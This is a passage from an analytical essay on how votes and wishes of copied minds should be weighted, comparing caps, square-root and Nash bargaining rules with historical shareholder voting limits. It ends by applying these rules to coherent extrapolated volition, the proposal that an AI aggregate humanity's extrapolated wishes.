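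Officials would also have to decide what counts as divergence. Schwitzgebel raises a similar question about whether the death of a duplicate is as bad as an ordinary death. It might depend on how different the duplicate has become, or living independently might matter in itself. He imagines two duplicates who separated twenty years ago but have lived almost identical lives. If officials restore full votes only when duplicates become different, these two will still share a vote despite having separate friends and families. They will each have a full vote if time apart is enough, even though one's ballot still predicts the other's.

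Time is easier to measure, but a waiting period would only delay the growth of a lineage's power. Schwitzgebel thinks even a seven-year wait could lead to political chaos after a few election cycles. Suppose one person and all her copies each make one new copy a year. After ten years there are 1,024 of them, and seven years later they all have full votes.

Restoration also changes what should happen when copies merge. Under a strictly shared vote, it is safe to add up their shares, because the total can never exceed one. If 22 copies had regained full votes, adding them up would give the merged mind 22 votes. The law would have to limit each mind to one vote, so the copies would lose 21 votes by merging.

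*Ideas wanted* also suggests letting representation grow with experience. Each mind would contribute memories to an artificial representative instead of electing a leader, and the representative's builders would remove or merge duplicates. A new copy would add almost nothing, while one who had lost a child or lived in poverty would add something the representative needed to understand. But remembering poverty would not commit the representative to any policy on it, and contributors could not remove the representative if it ignored them.

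Slower restoration makes buying an election more expensive, but not impossible. For any d above 0, the lineage's total grows without limit as n increases. At a restoration of 1 percent, a lineage of a million would have about 10,000 votes, unless the law also set a maximum.

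## Capped and diminishing weight for copies

A legislator might think that 10,000 votes is too many for a lineage of a million and that one is too few. She needs a weight function that rises with the number of copies, but more slowly as that number grows, or only up to a cap.

The simplest rule is a fixed cap, W(n) = min(n, c), which gives every copy a full vote until the lineage has c votes. Under a square-root rule, W(n) = √n, the total keeps rising, but each new copy adds less than the one before. Blueberry, a commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, suggested counting Dr. Evil's first clone as 1/10 of a person, the next as 1/100 and so on. The series 1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + ... never exceeds 10/9, so a trillion clones would add less than 1/9 of a vote.

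| Members of the lineage | Cap of five | Square root | Blueberry's series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 1.11 |
| 22 | 5 | 4.69 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 1.11 |
| 1 trillion | 5 | 1 million | 1.11 |

Blueberry applied the series to goals, not lineages, so a billion strangers who all wanted cleaner rivers might have 1.11 votes between them. Applying the series only within a lineage avoids this.

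A legislator could also limit each lineage to a share of the total voting weight, such as one-tenth. The lineage's weight then depends on how many other minds there are, so W(n) alone cannot describe it.

All these rules work much better against one rich buyer than against a movement. In the country where ten million voters split 50.5 to 49.5 percent, the losing side needs more than 100,000 extra votes to win. The table compares how many copies a single supporter would have to make with how many would be needed if many supporters made one each.

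| Rule | One supporter makes all the copies | Many supporters make one copy each |
|---|---|---|
| Per-copy | 100,001 | 100,001 |
| Cap of five | No number is enough | 100,001 |
| Square root | About 10 billion | 241,422 |
| Blueberry's series | No number is enough | 1,000,001 |

A cap of five gives no protection against the movement, because each member is copied only once. A party with 4.95 million supporters could easily find 100,001 willing to be copied, especially if it paid them.

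### Doubling lineages of different sizes

Doubling everyone is a harder test for a weighting rule when some lineages are already larger than others.

Suppose a lineage of ten supports A, and four people without copies support B. With a cap of five votes per lineage, A wins by 5 to 4. Now every mind makes one copy. The lineage of ten grows to 20 but still has five votes, while each of the other four people becomes a lineage of two with two votes. B wins by 8 to 5, although 71 percent of the minds support A both before and after the copying. If officials replaced every mind with five duplicates, every lineage would reach the cap of five votes, which amounts to one vote per lineage.

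Blueberry's series has the same defect, though showing it takes a larger example. Nineteen lineages of ten outvote 21 uncopied people by 21.1 to 21, but after everyone is copied once, the lineages of ten, now twenty, lose by 21.1 to 23.1.

The square root passes the test because replacing every mind with k duplicates turns √n into √(kn), which multiplies every lineage's weight by √k. Among weight functions W(n) that never fall as n rises, the powers of n are the only ones that behave this way. The proof assumes that each lineage votes as a block and that uniform replication never changes the result of a two-candidate weighted vote.

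1. For a given k, replication multiplies the weight of a lineage of size n by W(kn)/W(n). Suppose this factor were larger for size n than for size m. Then W(n)/W(m) would be smaller than W(kn)/W(km), and some fraction p/q would lie between them. Let q lineages of size n support A and p lineages of size m support B. B wins at first, because qW(n) is less than pW(m), but A wins after replication, because qW(kn) is more than pW(km). The factor must therefore be the same for lineages of every size.
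2. For a lineage of one, the factor is W(k)/W(1), which is W(k). So W(kn) = W(k) × W(n) for every k and n.
3. Write W(2) as 2ᵃ. For any n and any whole number t, nᵗ lies between two neighbouring powers of 2, say 2ˢ and 2ˢ⁺¹. Since W never falls, W(n)ᵗ lies between W(2)ˢ and W(2)ˢ⁺¹. In logarithms to base 2, log n lies between s/t and (s + 1)/t, while log W(n) lies between a times each of those numbers. We can make t as large as we like, which squeezes both gaps to nothing and leaves log W(n) = a log n, or W(n) = nᵃ.

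Per-lineage weighting is the case a = 0, the square root is a = 1/2, and per-copy weighting is a = 1. (If W(1) were not 1, the weights would be proportional to nᵃ.) Without the condition that W never falls, odder rules would also be allowed. For example, each lineage could get as many votes as the largest power of 3 that divides its size, so a lineage of nine would have nine votes and a lineage of ten would have one.

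*Voting in corporations* (Miller, 2021) describes the same family for shareholders, with n as the number of shares. An exponent of 0 gives each shareholder one vote, an exponent of 1 gives each share one vote, and an exponent of 1/2 gives the "square-root voting" that Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed in 2014.

The test does not help in choosing an exponent. It even allows a = 2, which would give a lineage of 22 members 484 votes. Someone who wants weight to diminish needs another reason to choose an exponent below 1.

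Share caps also pass the test, because uniform replication doesn't change anyone's share, but they need careful wording. In the example with 14 minds, suppose no lineage may have more votes than one-third of the number of minds. The lineage of ten gets 4.67 votes and beats the other four people. After everyone doubles, it gets 9.33 votes and beats the others, who now have eight. In both cases the lineage has 54 percent of the votes counted, so the "one-third" cap leaves it with a majority.

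Pennsylvania seems to have made this mistake in 1849. *The Government of Business Corporations* (Ratner 1970) quotes a law under which no shareholder could have more than one-third of the votes to which all the shares would be entitled. Read literally, it cut a holder of 80 shares out of 100 to 33 votes, still enough to outvote the other 20. To keep a lineage to one-third of the votes counted, officials must give it half as many votes as everyone else has together. In the example, that is two votes against four, and A loses both before and after doubling.

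A share cap can also be far too loose in a large population. The supporter who makes 100,001 copies in a country of ten million ends up with 0.99 percent of its minds, so a 1 percent cap would not stop her.

### Copies as repeated evidence

One reason to give later copies less weight is that they tell us less. Suppose voters are estimating what a bridge will cost, and the best available answer is an average of their estimates. Each voter's error has variance v, a measure of how widely such errors spread, and the errors of any two members of a lineage have correlation r. The average of n members' estimates then has variance

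v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the *effective number* of independent judges in the lineage. If different lineages make their errors independently, weighting each lineage's average by its effective number gives the most accurate overall estimate.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
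|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 22 | 22 | 7.10 | 1.91 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.91 | 1.998 | 1 |
| Upper limit | None | 10 | 2 | 1 |

As the number of copies grows, their combined weight approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of copies counts for more than two independent people. Giving each copy a full vote suits copies whose errors are unrelated, while giving the whole lineage one vote suits copies who always make the same mistakes. A new copy has the original's education, memories and blind spots, so the correlation between their errors starts near 1 and should fall as the copy learns things the original doesn't know.

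Officials would find it hard to measure r, the correlation between copies' errors. It differs from the correlation between their opinions, since two copies may agree because both are right. Officials would need a record of past questions whose answers later became known, and few elections produce one.

When r is between 0 and 1, the effective number is not a power of n, so it fails the doubling test. With r at 0.5, five lineages of ten beat nine uncopied people by 9.1 to 9, but lose by 9.5 to 12 after everyone doubles. In this case, the failure seems to count against the test. An uncopied person's first copy adds a third of an independent opinion, whereas ten more copies in a lineage of ten add less than a tenth of one in total. Doubling everyone therefore adds more information to the side of the nine, so the best estimate should change.

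### Penrose's square root

Square-root weighting also arose separately in the theory of federations. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed that nations in a world assembly should have votes in proportion to the square roots of their populations, so that citizens of large and small countries would have equal power. A citizen of a large country is less likely to cast the deciding vote within it, but that chance falls only with the square root of the population, so giving the country votes in proportion to the square root offsets the disadvantage.

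Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, aim instead to maximise the total expected welfare of everyone in the union. Each country sends one representative, who votes with the majority at home. They show that if preferences in different countries are independent, the best weight for a country is the expected surplus of its people who agree with its vote over those who disagree. If 62 percent of its people favour a proposal and 38 percent oppose it, the surplus is 24 percent of its population.

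In their simplest example, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three, and every citizen is equally likely to favour either side. The three citizens all agree a quarter of the time, a surplus of three votes, and otherwise split 2 to 1, a surplus of one. The expected surplus is 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, under which any two countries can outvote the third. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 would let the large country decide everything. If each citizen gains 1 from a result she wants and loses 1 from a result she doesn't, expected total welfare is 1.75 with the first weights and 1.5 with the second.

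When a large country's citizens decide independently, the expected surplus is about 0.8 times the square root of their number. It is about 8 in a group of 100 and 80 in a group of 10,000. This square-root growth again gives Penrose's weights.

But Barberà and Jackson also consider countries made up of blocks, such as farmers or union members, whose members always agree. If larger countries have more blocks of the same size, weights proportional to the square root of population are still approximately right. If every country has the same number of blocks, and the blocks are bigger in larger countries, the best weights are proportional to population. The Nice Treaty's voting weights for the European Union's Council of Ministers resemble the weights for blocks of a million people each, while the draft constitution of 2003 proposed proportional weights. Barberà and Jackson argue that the choice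 between the two depends on how people's preferences cluster.

New copies who share all their interests are a single block. If a delegate for 22 of them votes for B, we can infer that B would benefit all 22, so the delegate should have 22 votes. If the 22 had independent preferences, her vote would indicate an expected surplus of only 3.7, because many members would probably be on the losing side. (This assumes that she follows the majority in her lineage. A delegate who ignored it should have no weight.)

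The square-root law is a poor argument for giving a lineage √n votes. The law applies only if members vote as if each had tossed a coin, which is least true just after copying, and if they send one delegate. If copies have diverged and each casts her own ballot, nobody has to guess how many of them would benefit, and counting every ballot fully maximizes total welfare under these assumptions.

How much weight copies should get depends on the purpose of voting. If votes are evidence about what is true, 22 copies who always make the same mistakes should get one vote between them. But if votes show what is good for each voter, the copies should get 22 votes, even if their interests always coincide. Most elections serve both purposes, and no one has a formula for combining them.

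### The case for a compromise

Barberà and Jackson point out that maximising total welfare can treat people in different countries very unequally. In their example, if the three citizens of the large country always agreed, the best weights would be 1, 1 and 3, and the two small countries would never affect a decision. A buyer who makes enough copies of herself puts everyone else in the same position as the small countries. The strongest argument for diminishing weight is that it limits this domination without leaving the copies powerless.

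Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument about shareholders in his plan for a national bank, which Ratner quotes. He thought one vote per share would make it too easy for a few large holders to combine and monopolise the bank, while one vote per holder would give large holders less weight than was reasonable for their stake. He concluded that "a prudent mean is to be preferred".

A compromise between one vote per lineage and one vote per copy can protect both copies and other people, but only if it gives copies enough weight. In the country where 990 people without copies could outvote ten lineages of 1,000 and legalise deleting unprofitable copies, square-root weighting raises the copies' total only from 10 votes to 316, so they still lose. They would win with an exponent above about 0.67, or with a cap of 100 votes per lineage, which would give them 1,000 votes to 990.

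Hamilton's argument rules out both extremes but doesn't specify a rule between them, and early companies tried many. *The Government of India*, a digest of statute law, records a charter of 1698 under which no member of the East India Company could cast more than five votes. According to Ratner, American turnpike companies usually capped each shareholder at ten or twenty votes. Pennsylvania's sliding scale of 1836 gave six votes for ten shares, eleven for thirty and eighteen for a hundred. Up to a thousand shares, the number of votes is fairly close to twice the square root of the number of shares, though nothing suggests that the legislators intended this.

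### Copying openly and copying in secret

All the calculations so far assume that officials know which minds belong to which lineage. If they don't, a lineage could gain weight by *splitting*, or presenting itself as several unrelated lineages. Under a cap of five, a lineage of 22 could register as four lineages of five and one of two, which would give it 22 votes instead of five. In the election that A leads by 60 to 40, B would then win by 61 to 60.

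We might want a weight function that gives nobody a reason to make copies and nobody a reason to hide them. To remove the gain from copying, an additional member must never raise a lineage's total:

W(n + 1) ≤ W(n).

To remove the gain from splitting, a lineage of n + 1 must do no better by passing off one member as a stranger:

W(n) + W(1) ≤ W(n + 1).

Together these give W(n) + W(1) ≤ W(n), so W(1) ≤ 0. A person without copies would then have no vote or a negative one, so no rule that gives ordinary people a vote can achieve both aims.

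Per-lineage weighting ensures that a lineage gains no votes by making copies it declares, and per-copy weighting ensures that it gains none by passing a copy off as a stranger. The rules in between generally do neither. Under the square-root rule, a lineage of 22 has 4.69 votes. Adding a declared copy would raise this to 4.80, while adding a copy that passed as a stranger would raise the combined total to 5.69.

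Reducing the weight of open copies increases the incentive to hide them by the same amount. Let d be the weight that an openly registered copy adds, W(n + 1) − W(n). A hidden copy always adds W(1), which is one full vote, so hiding it gains an extra 1 − d. The gain from open copying and the extra gain from hiding therefore add up to one vote under every weight function. For example, cutting d from 1 to 0.1 lowers the gain from open copying by 0.9 of a vote and raises the extra gain from hiding by 0.9. If hiding takes no money or effort and always works, every weight function gives the same result as one vote per copy.

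The false-name-proof rules for online polls avoid this only by making the result depend very little on how many people support each side. They also change how votes produce a winner, whereas the rules here add up the weights.

Miller has a closely related result about shareholders. His axiom of *reallocation invariance* requires that the outcome stay the same when shareholders who want the same result move shares among themselves, whether they split a large holding among several companies or pool small ones in a single company. He proved that a rule satisfies the axiom if and only if the outcome depends only on the proportions of shares that supporters and opponents hold. An earlier version, *Corporate Voting* (Miller 2017), showed that 1 is the only exponent that satisfies the axiom when the side with more weight wins.

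For lineages, the corresponding requirement is W(m + n) = W(m) + W(n), which makes every copy worth one vote. Diminishing weights also fail another of Miller's axioms, *merger consistency*, which requires that if two companies would each reach the same decision, the company formed by merging them would reach it too. Merger consistency resembles reinforcement but also applies when the same people belong to both groups.

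Suppose Dan has 52 copies in the north, opposed by 48 copies of Ann, and 52 in the south, opposed by 48 copies of Bob. With square-root weights, and not counting the originals, Dan wins each region by 7.2 votes to 6.9. If the regions unite, his 104 copies have 10.2 votes, while Ann's and Bob's copies have 13.9 between them. Dan loses the union despite winning both regions, because the square root now applies to his northern and southern copies together.

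A company does not usually mind if someone gains votes by buying shares, since the buyer pays for them and a previous owner gives them up. It only needs to stop shareholders from gaining votes by splitting or pooling their holdings, and one vote per share is enough for that. A society worried about copies, by contrast, also wants to remove the reward for acquiring more votes, which one vote per copy does not do.

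### Split stock in the East India Company

The East India Company, which ruled much of India in the late eighteenth century, had a cap on votes that rich shareholders could evade by splitting their stock. Bowen (1991), in *The ‘Little Parliament’*, notes that before 1773 everyone with at least £500 of stock could vote in the company's elections. Large holders had no more votes than small ones, so the system was close to per-lineage weighting with a minimum holding. But a rich man could divide his stock into £500 parcels and put them in the names of friends who would vote as he wished. Robert Clive, who had made a fortune in Bengal, spent £100,000 on stock for this purpose, enough for up to 200 votes.

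Parliament responded in 1767 with an Act that barred people from voting until they had held their stock for six months. Splitting continued, but the delay made it riskier. In 1769 Laurence Sulivan, one of the company's leading politicians, belonged to a syndicate that borrowed stock at a high price to create votes. Bad news from India then drove the price down, and the syndicate could not meet its debts.

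In 1773 the East India Company moved to a sliding scale that gave a holder one vote for £1,000 of stock, two for £3,000, three for £6,000 and a maximum of four for £10,000 or more. This gave large holders more influence, but someone with £10,000 could still turn four votes into ten by splitting the stock among ten names.

Caps on shareholders' votes mostly disappeared during the following century or so, and historians explain this in two ways. Miller cites research by Eric Hilt suggesting that splitting may have led companies to adopt one vote per share. Ratner describes a long political struggle in which corporations, probably under pressure from large shareholders, asked legislatures to relax the limits. If Ratner is right, the caps may have disappeared because they constrained powerful people, which would mean they were at least partly working.

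Some companies still use voting ceilings. Miller cites a study that found them at 15 percent of the companies in the FTSEurofirst 300, an index of large European firms. He also notes that in 1980 a Canadian court struck down a limit of 1,000 votes because it violated the equality of shareholders.

Copies might be harder to police than borrowed stock. Clive's friends were separate people who could have kept the stock or voted against him. A new copy of Clive would have wanted what he wanted. The total stock was also fixed at any given time, so he had to find a seller to get more.

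### What proof of origin would have to establish

A cap needs a way of deciding which votes to count together, and this can go wrong. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Board's Application of a Voting Limitation* reports a 2022 decision about CCSB Financial, whose charter stopped any shareholder from casting more than 10 percent of the votes. During a contested election, the directors declared that several opponents were acting in concert, added their shares together and ignored every vote above the limit, so the opponents' candidates lost. The court held that the directors had misapplied the charter and that the provision was unenforceable on equitable grounds.

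Grouping minds by how they vote would allow the same abuse, since officials could merge their opponents and leave their friends separate. Proof of origin is safer because descent is a fact about the past and doesn't depend on anyone's politics. But a useful proof would have to establish several things.

First, officials would have to show that a mind is not a copy of anyone already registered. A certificate that Rose descends from Ruth is easy to interpret, but a stranger who claims to descend from nobody is harder to assess, since officials must rule out every possible ancestor. They could compare her with every mind on the register, but a copy could alter itself enough to pass, and some unrelated minds may be similar by chance. A log of every copying event would be better evidence, provided it covered every computer that could run a mind. A single unrecorded machine, perhaps in another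 country, could produce any number of apparent strangers.

Second, the proof would have to be tied to the mind itself, not to whoever vouches for it. Clive's nominees were real people with genuine papers. Ruth could likewise pay a thousand people without copies to each claim one of her copies as their own. Under a cap of five, each copy would get a full vote, because none of the thousand lineages would be near its limit.

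A law that capped the votes of copies would need a rule for minds whose origins nobody can establish, such as copies who escaped from a thief or whose records burned in a fire. Giving each of them a full vote would reward anyone who destroyed records, while refusing them all would punish the thief's victims. Officials could treat all undocumented minds as one lineage with a single capped total. This would remove the reward for destroying records but force strangers to share a few votes.

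Penalties could make up for some gaps in the proof. Suppose officials catch a hidden copy with probability p, strike it off and take F votes from its lineage. Hiding it then gains (1 − p) − pF votes on average, while registering it gains d. Registration is at least as good when

p ≥ (1 − d) / (1 + F).

Once a lineage reaches its limit, d is zero. A lineage with one vote can lose at most that vote, so officials must catch half of all hidden copies to deter it. A lineage with five votes has more to lose, so catching one in six is enough. A cap of five therefore has a small advantage over a single shared vote, but not against large-scale hiding, because someone with a thousand hidden copies can still lose the lineage's five votes only once. The penalty would also fall on members who knew nothing about the fraud.

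### Seats in the European Parliament

Caps work best when the units can't easily split. The Treaty on European Union gives each member state at least six seats in the European Parliament and at most 96. Between those limits, larger countries have more seats but fewer per person. Germany, with about 84 million people, has 96, while Malta, with a little over half a million, has six. Malta therefore has roughly ten times as many seats per person as Germany.

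Germany could gain many seats by splitting. If its 16 federal states became separate members, the minimum of six seats each would give them 96 in total, and the larger states would probably get many more. North Rhine-Westphalia has about as many people as the Netherlands, which elected 31 members in 2024.

Nobody worries that Germany will split into smaller states to gain seats in one of the European Union's institutions, because becoming a member state is slow and public. Each new state would have to apply, and every existing member would have to agree to admit it. Germans would also have to give up their shared country. A lineage of copied minds can split without anyone else's consent, and it loses only a record of its ancestry.

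## Weighting copies in coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) calls for an AI that models every mind in detail. A lineage of copies that hides its ancestry from election officials might not be able to hide it from such an AI. Even if this made copies easy to detect, someone would still have to decide how much their wishes count, and Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining the wishes of different people.

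### What the AI extrapolates

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. The AI would make the same kind of correction for each person, by modelling them and estimating what they would want if they knew more, had longer to think and were closer to the person they wish they were. It would also predict how people would influence each other as they matured.

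Yudkowsky uses three provisional measures of how far to trust the result:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Someone might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that the AI cannot foresee.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person as he is today. Fred would accept box B as soon as he saw inside it, but he might find a very distant wish incomprehensible.

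Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, with little muddle or spread, and nobody strongly objects. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI should also require much wider agreement to steer the world into one specific future than to avoid one. If wishes don't cohere, the AI should not force an answer. It might try a slightly different method of extrapolation, and if that also fails, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

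Numbers, strength and clarity all matter, but Yudkowsky does not say how much of one makes up for a lack of another. He also had doubts about these rules before he published them. If the AI's first set of rules required too much agreement, people might never be able to replace it with a better one, so he came to see the coherence rules mainly as features of a possible later system.

Yudkowsky would start by counting the billions of humans alive "today" and let them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He gives no rule for people who copy themselves.

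### Does coherence replace counting?

In the discussion of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Mitchell_Porter argued that the C in CEV stands for "coherent, not collective". On his reading, the AI would work out how human beings make decisions in general, derive an ideal version of that process, and then apply it to the world. Such an AI would learn little more about human decision-making from a trillion copies of Dr. Evil than from one.

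This is a good reply for values that almost all humans share. But Mitchell_Porter accepted that the AI would need some method of combining personal utilities, and thought the AI should derive that method from human psychology instead of taking it from programmers. If people still disagreed after reflection about how to count copies, the AI would need a way to combine their views on that too.

Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect less disagreement than we see now. Some conflicts rest on factual mistakes that better knowledge would correct. He also suggests that opposing hatreds, such as those between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But the hatreds cancel only if they are roughly equal in strength. If one side copied its most hostile members, some of its hatred would be left over.

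Copies also agree with each other unusually well, so coherence is a weak defence against them. One commenter objected that a supervillain's values would not cohere with everyone else's. Elithrion replied that the 99 percent of humans who were Dr. Evil would cohere more than the 1 percent who were not. D_Alex thought the 1 percent would prevail, but that depends on each copy wanting to rule in person.

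Extrapolation might instead reform Dr. Evil. Vladimir_Nesov argued that nearly everyone has some sympathy for other people, so even a very bad person's extrapolated wishes would leave a sizeable share of the universe to others. Dai answered that humans also have desires that conflict with sympathy, such as wanting to see their enemies suffer. Baughn thought we should conservatively assume that Dr. Evil would still be evil after reflection, perhaps because of brain damage.

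Copying could also make humanity's wishes harder to predict. Yudkowsky hopes that an AI could predict some wishes of a whole planet more reliably than those of one person, which is plausible if people's uncertainties are largely independent. If each of a billion strangers has an independent 30 percent chance of changing her mind about a question after reflection, the AI can be almost certain that about 30 percent of them will. But if the billion are copies who would all reach the same conclusion, there is a 30 percent chance that all of them change their minds and a 70 percent chance that none do. A population dominated by one lineage therefore has as much spread as one person, and an AI that refuses to guess might have to leave the question open.

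The AI's caution gives some protection. The commenter blogospheroid pointed out that a world ruled by Dr. Evil is a very specific future, so steering towards it should require a great deal of agreement. Another commenter, novalis, asked how to measure a future's specificity. Blogospheroid suggested measuring the choices that the future would take away, weighted by the number of people who would lose them. Novalis objected that this did not determine which choices count or how to weigh people not yet born. The measure also brings back the problem of copies, because the AI would have to decide how many people Dr. Evil and his copies count as.

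Caution may even reduce the number of copies needed by someone who only wants to block things. In a population of eight billion, Dr. Evil would need about eight billion copies to match everyone else, but only about 890 million to make up 10 percent of the total. If a determined 10 percent can block a wish that most people hold weakly, he could obstruct many projects long before he could impose his own.

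Yudkowsky's examples describe disagreement in percentages of humanity, which requires counting people. He worries, for instance, that 80 percent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. Coherence may leave fewer conflicts that need a weighting rule, but it does not supply the rule.

### Adding up wishes

Suppose that after extrapolation, Ann and Bob still disagree about an empty planet. Ann wants it left wild and Bob wants it covered in cities. If a fraction x stays wild, Ann gains x and Bob gains 1 − x. Ann then makes two copies of herself, who care about the same wilderness.

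One method is to add up everyone's gains and choose the outcome with the highest total. Uniform replication multiplies the total for every outcome by k, so the best outcome stays the same. Selective copying multiplies the weight on one person's wishes by the size of her lineage, and the total becomes

3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x.

The total is highest when x, Ann's share of the planet, is 1, so she gets all of it. Before Ann was copied, the total was 1 however the AI divided the planet, so every division was equally good. Ann's weight has only tripled, but Bob gets nothing, and a single copy of her would have had the same result.

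The change is less abrupt if each extra piece of land matters less than the last. Suppose Ann's gain is √x and Bob's is √(1 − x), where x is the share of land left wild. The best division leaves half the land wild when there is one Ann and 90 percent when there are three.

Adding up wishes also requires a common scale. Another reader of Dai's story illustrated this with an AI whose instructions are in a sealed envelope. If the envelope is equally likely to contain either of two utility functions, the AI can't calculate which action is best on average until it knows how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other. The same kind of comparison determines how much Ann counts relative to Bob. Tripling the values in Ann's utility function has the same effect on the sum as adding two copies of her. A ban on copying would therefore not be enough if people could instead build one mind with extraordinarily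 intense wishes.

### Bargaining over the result

John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution avoids the problem of scale. It chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. Multiplying Ann's numbers by three multiplies every outcome's product by three, so the best outcome does not change.

If disagreement leaves the planet empty and neither Ann nor Bob gains from that, the AI maximises x(1 − x) and leaves half the planet wild. With three Anns, each of whom gains x, it maximises x³(1 − x). The slope, 3x² − 4x³, is zero at x = 3/4, so the Anns get three-quarters. If Ann and Bob each make one copy instead, the AI maximises x²(1 − x)² and again leaves half the planet wild.

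Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that replication can explain unequal bargaining power. When n copies of Ann face m copies of Bob, the ordinary Nash solution gives the same result as a two-person version in which Ann's gain is raised to the power n and Bob's to the power m. In this example, Ann's share is n/(n + m). Multiplying both numbers by k leaves her share unchanged, so the Nash solution is replication invariant, but her share still grows with every copy that Bob does not match.

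Not every bargaining solution gives copies extra weight. Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that everyone should get the same fraction of their best possible outcome. Ann's best outcome is the whole planet, and so is Bob's, so each should get half. Ann's copies have the same best outcome and benefit from the same wilderness, so adding them doesn't change the split.

This works only because the copies share the result. Suppose instead that Ann, her two copies and Bob each want a private estate. Both solutions then give each person a quarter of the planet. Ann and her copies get three-quarters in total, but Ann herself gets a quarter instead of the half she would have had without copies. Copying then benefits Ann only if she cares about her copies' estates as well as her own. William Thomson's 1986 paper on replication invariance examines this difference by comparing groups whose members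 have compatible interests with groups whose members compete.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution resists copying here because, much like the duplicate-ballot axiom, it ignores how many people want the same thing. This is also a serious drawback, since Bob still gets half the planet even if 99 unrelated people agree with Ann about the wilderness.

To ignore copies without ignoring strangers, the AI has to identify who belongs together. The economist John Harsanyi's *joint-bargaining paradox* is that, in Nash's bargaining theory, uniting can make people worse off, although people usually expect it to strengthen them. If three people divide £90 and value money equally, each gets £30. If two of them bargain as one party, each party gets £45, so each member of the pair gets only £22.50.

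Copying reverses the paradox. If two people would get £45 each and one of them becomes two separate bargainers, her lineage gets £60. Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues later extended the Nash solution to bargaining between groups, giving every group equal weight regardless of size. Each member of a group of three has an exponent of 1/3, so the three Anns together contribute x^(1/3) × x^(1/3) × x^(1/3) = x, and half the planet is again wild. Equal weight for groups might be unfair to a trade union, but it stops a lineage from gaining by copying itself. If each lineage is a group, 99 unrelated people who agree with Ann still count as 99 groups.

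| Method | One Ann, one Bob | Three Anns, one Bob | Two Anns, two Bobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains | Any division | 100% wild | Any division |
| Sum of square roots | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Nash | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nash, with equal weight per lineage | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Other weight functions can be used in the Nash solution in the same way. If the lineage's exponents add up to W(n), Ann's share against a single Bob is W(n)/(W(n) + 1). Three Anns get 75 percent under a cap of five votes and about 63 percent under the square-root rule. Among weight functions that never fall as n grows, again only the powers of n preserve the division between lineages of every size under uniform replication.

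Bargaining also requires a fallback in case people cannot agree. For CEV, the natural fallback is that the AI shuts down, which some people would mind less than others. If Bob would gain 0.2 from a shutdown, perhaps because he could build some cities without help, the AI maximises x(0.8 − x), and Ann's share falls from 50 to 40 percent. The Nash solution thus gives more to people who can manage without the AI, as well as to people with many copies.

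Yudkowsky might not accept bargaining as the AI's first method anyway. He wanted a sufficiently strong agreement to be able to rewrite the initial rules completely, rather than produce something like a political compromise. If 99 percent of the population were copies of Dr. Evil, allowing such a rewrite would be worse for everyone else than the Nash solution, which would at least leave them 1 percent of the planet.

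### Fixing the population at an earlier date

The AI could exclude copies by counting only people who were alive before copying became possible. In the discussion of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Blueberry suggested counting only people born before about 2005, at least in the first round. Others could then be included if those people's extrapolated wishes supported it. Blueberry argued that later rounds could add a few people who had been wrongly excluded, but ten trillion wrongly included copies would outvote everyone who wanted to remove them.

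Another commenter considered using the world population from around the year 2000, but asked why it would be fair to favour groups that had grown quickly since 1900. Using the 1900 population instead would raise the same question about growth since 1800. The choice of year makes a large difference, since Europe had about a quarter of the world's people in 1900 and only about an eighth in 2000.

The date is meant to stop people from changing the population to influence the AI, so any date before they had a reason to try would work. This objection would be decisive if the date were meant to identify the fairest possible population. Alexandros suggested the time when CEV was first proposed, which would be 2004. That date is less arbitrary than 1900 because before then nobody could have made copies or killed opponents to gain weight in a procedure that nobody had thought of.

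An early date has other drawbacks. If the AI started in 2045, a 2004 cutoff would exclude everyone under 40, probably more than half the people alive. Their parents would presumably want the AI to consider them, but they would not be counted themselves. The AI would also need to model people who had died since 2004, because if it counted only the survivors, Dr. Evil could still increase his share by killing people.

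Blueberry's other precautions against copying would exclude ordinary people from the first round, namely children, people with mental illnesses and anyone born through IVF. NancyLebovitz objected that children know things about their needs that most adults have forgotten, and that excluding people conceived by IVF from such an important decision would encourage prejudice against them. She thought requiring people to have developed in a human womb would be enough to prevent mass copying.

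The first round might also fail to admit everyone it should. A majority that benefited from excluding copies might vote to keep them out permanently, and Yudkowsky accepts that a majority could do something like this to a human minority. He would not write a bill of rights into the AI to prevent it, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

### Counting all possible human minds

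Alexandros also defended extrapolating from every human mind that could exist, instead of only those that do. Dr. Evil's copies would then add nothing, because they were already among the possible minds.

Dai replied that the AI would need a definition of "human" that could pick out human minds from all possible minds. Programmers could choose a typical human mind and include everything sufficiently similar to it, but their choice would determine the result. If they used the average of existing minds, Dr. Evil could shift it by copying himself. If eight billion ordinary people are at 0 on some scale and a trillion copies of Dr. Evil are at 100, the average is about 99.

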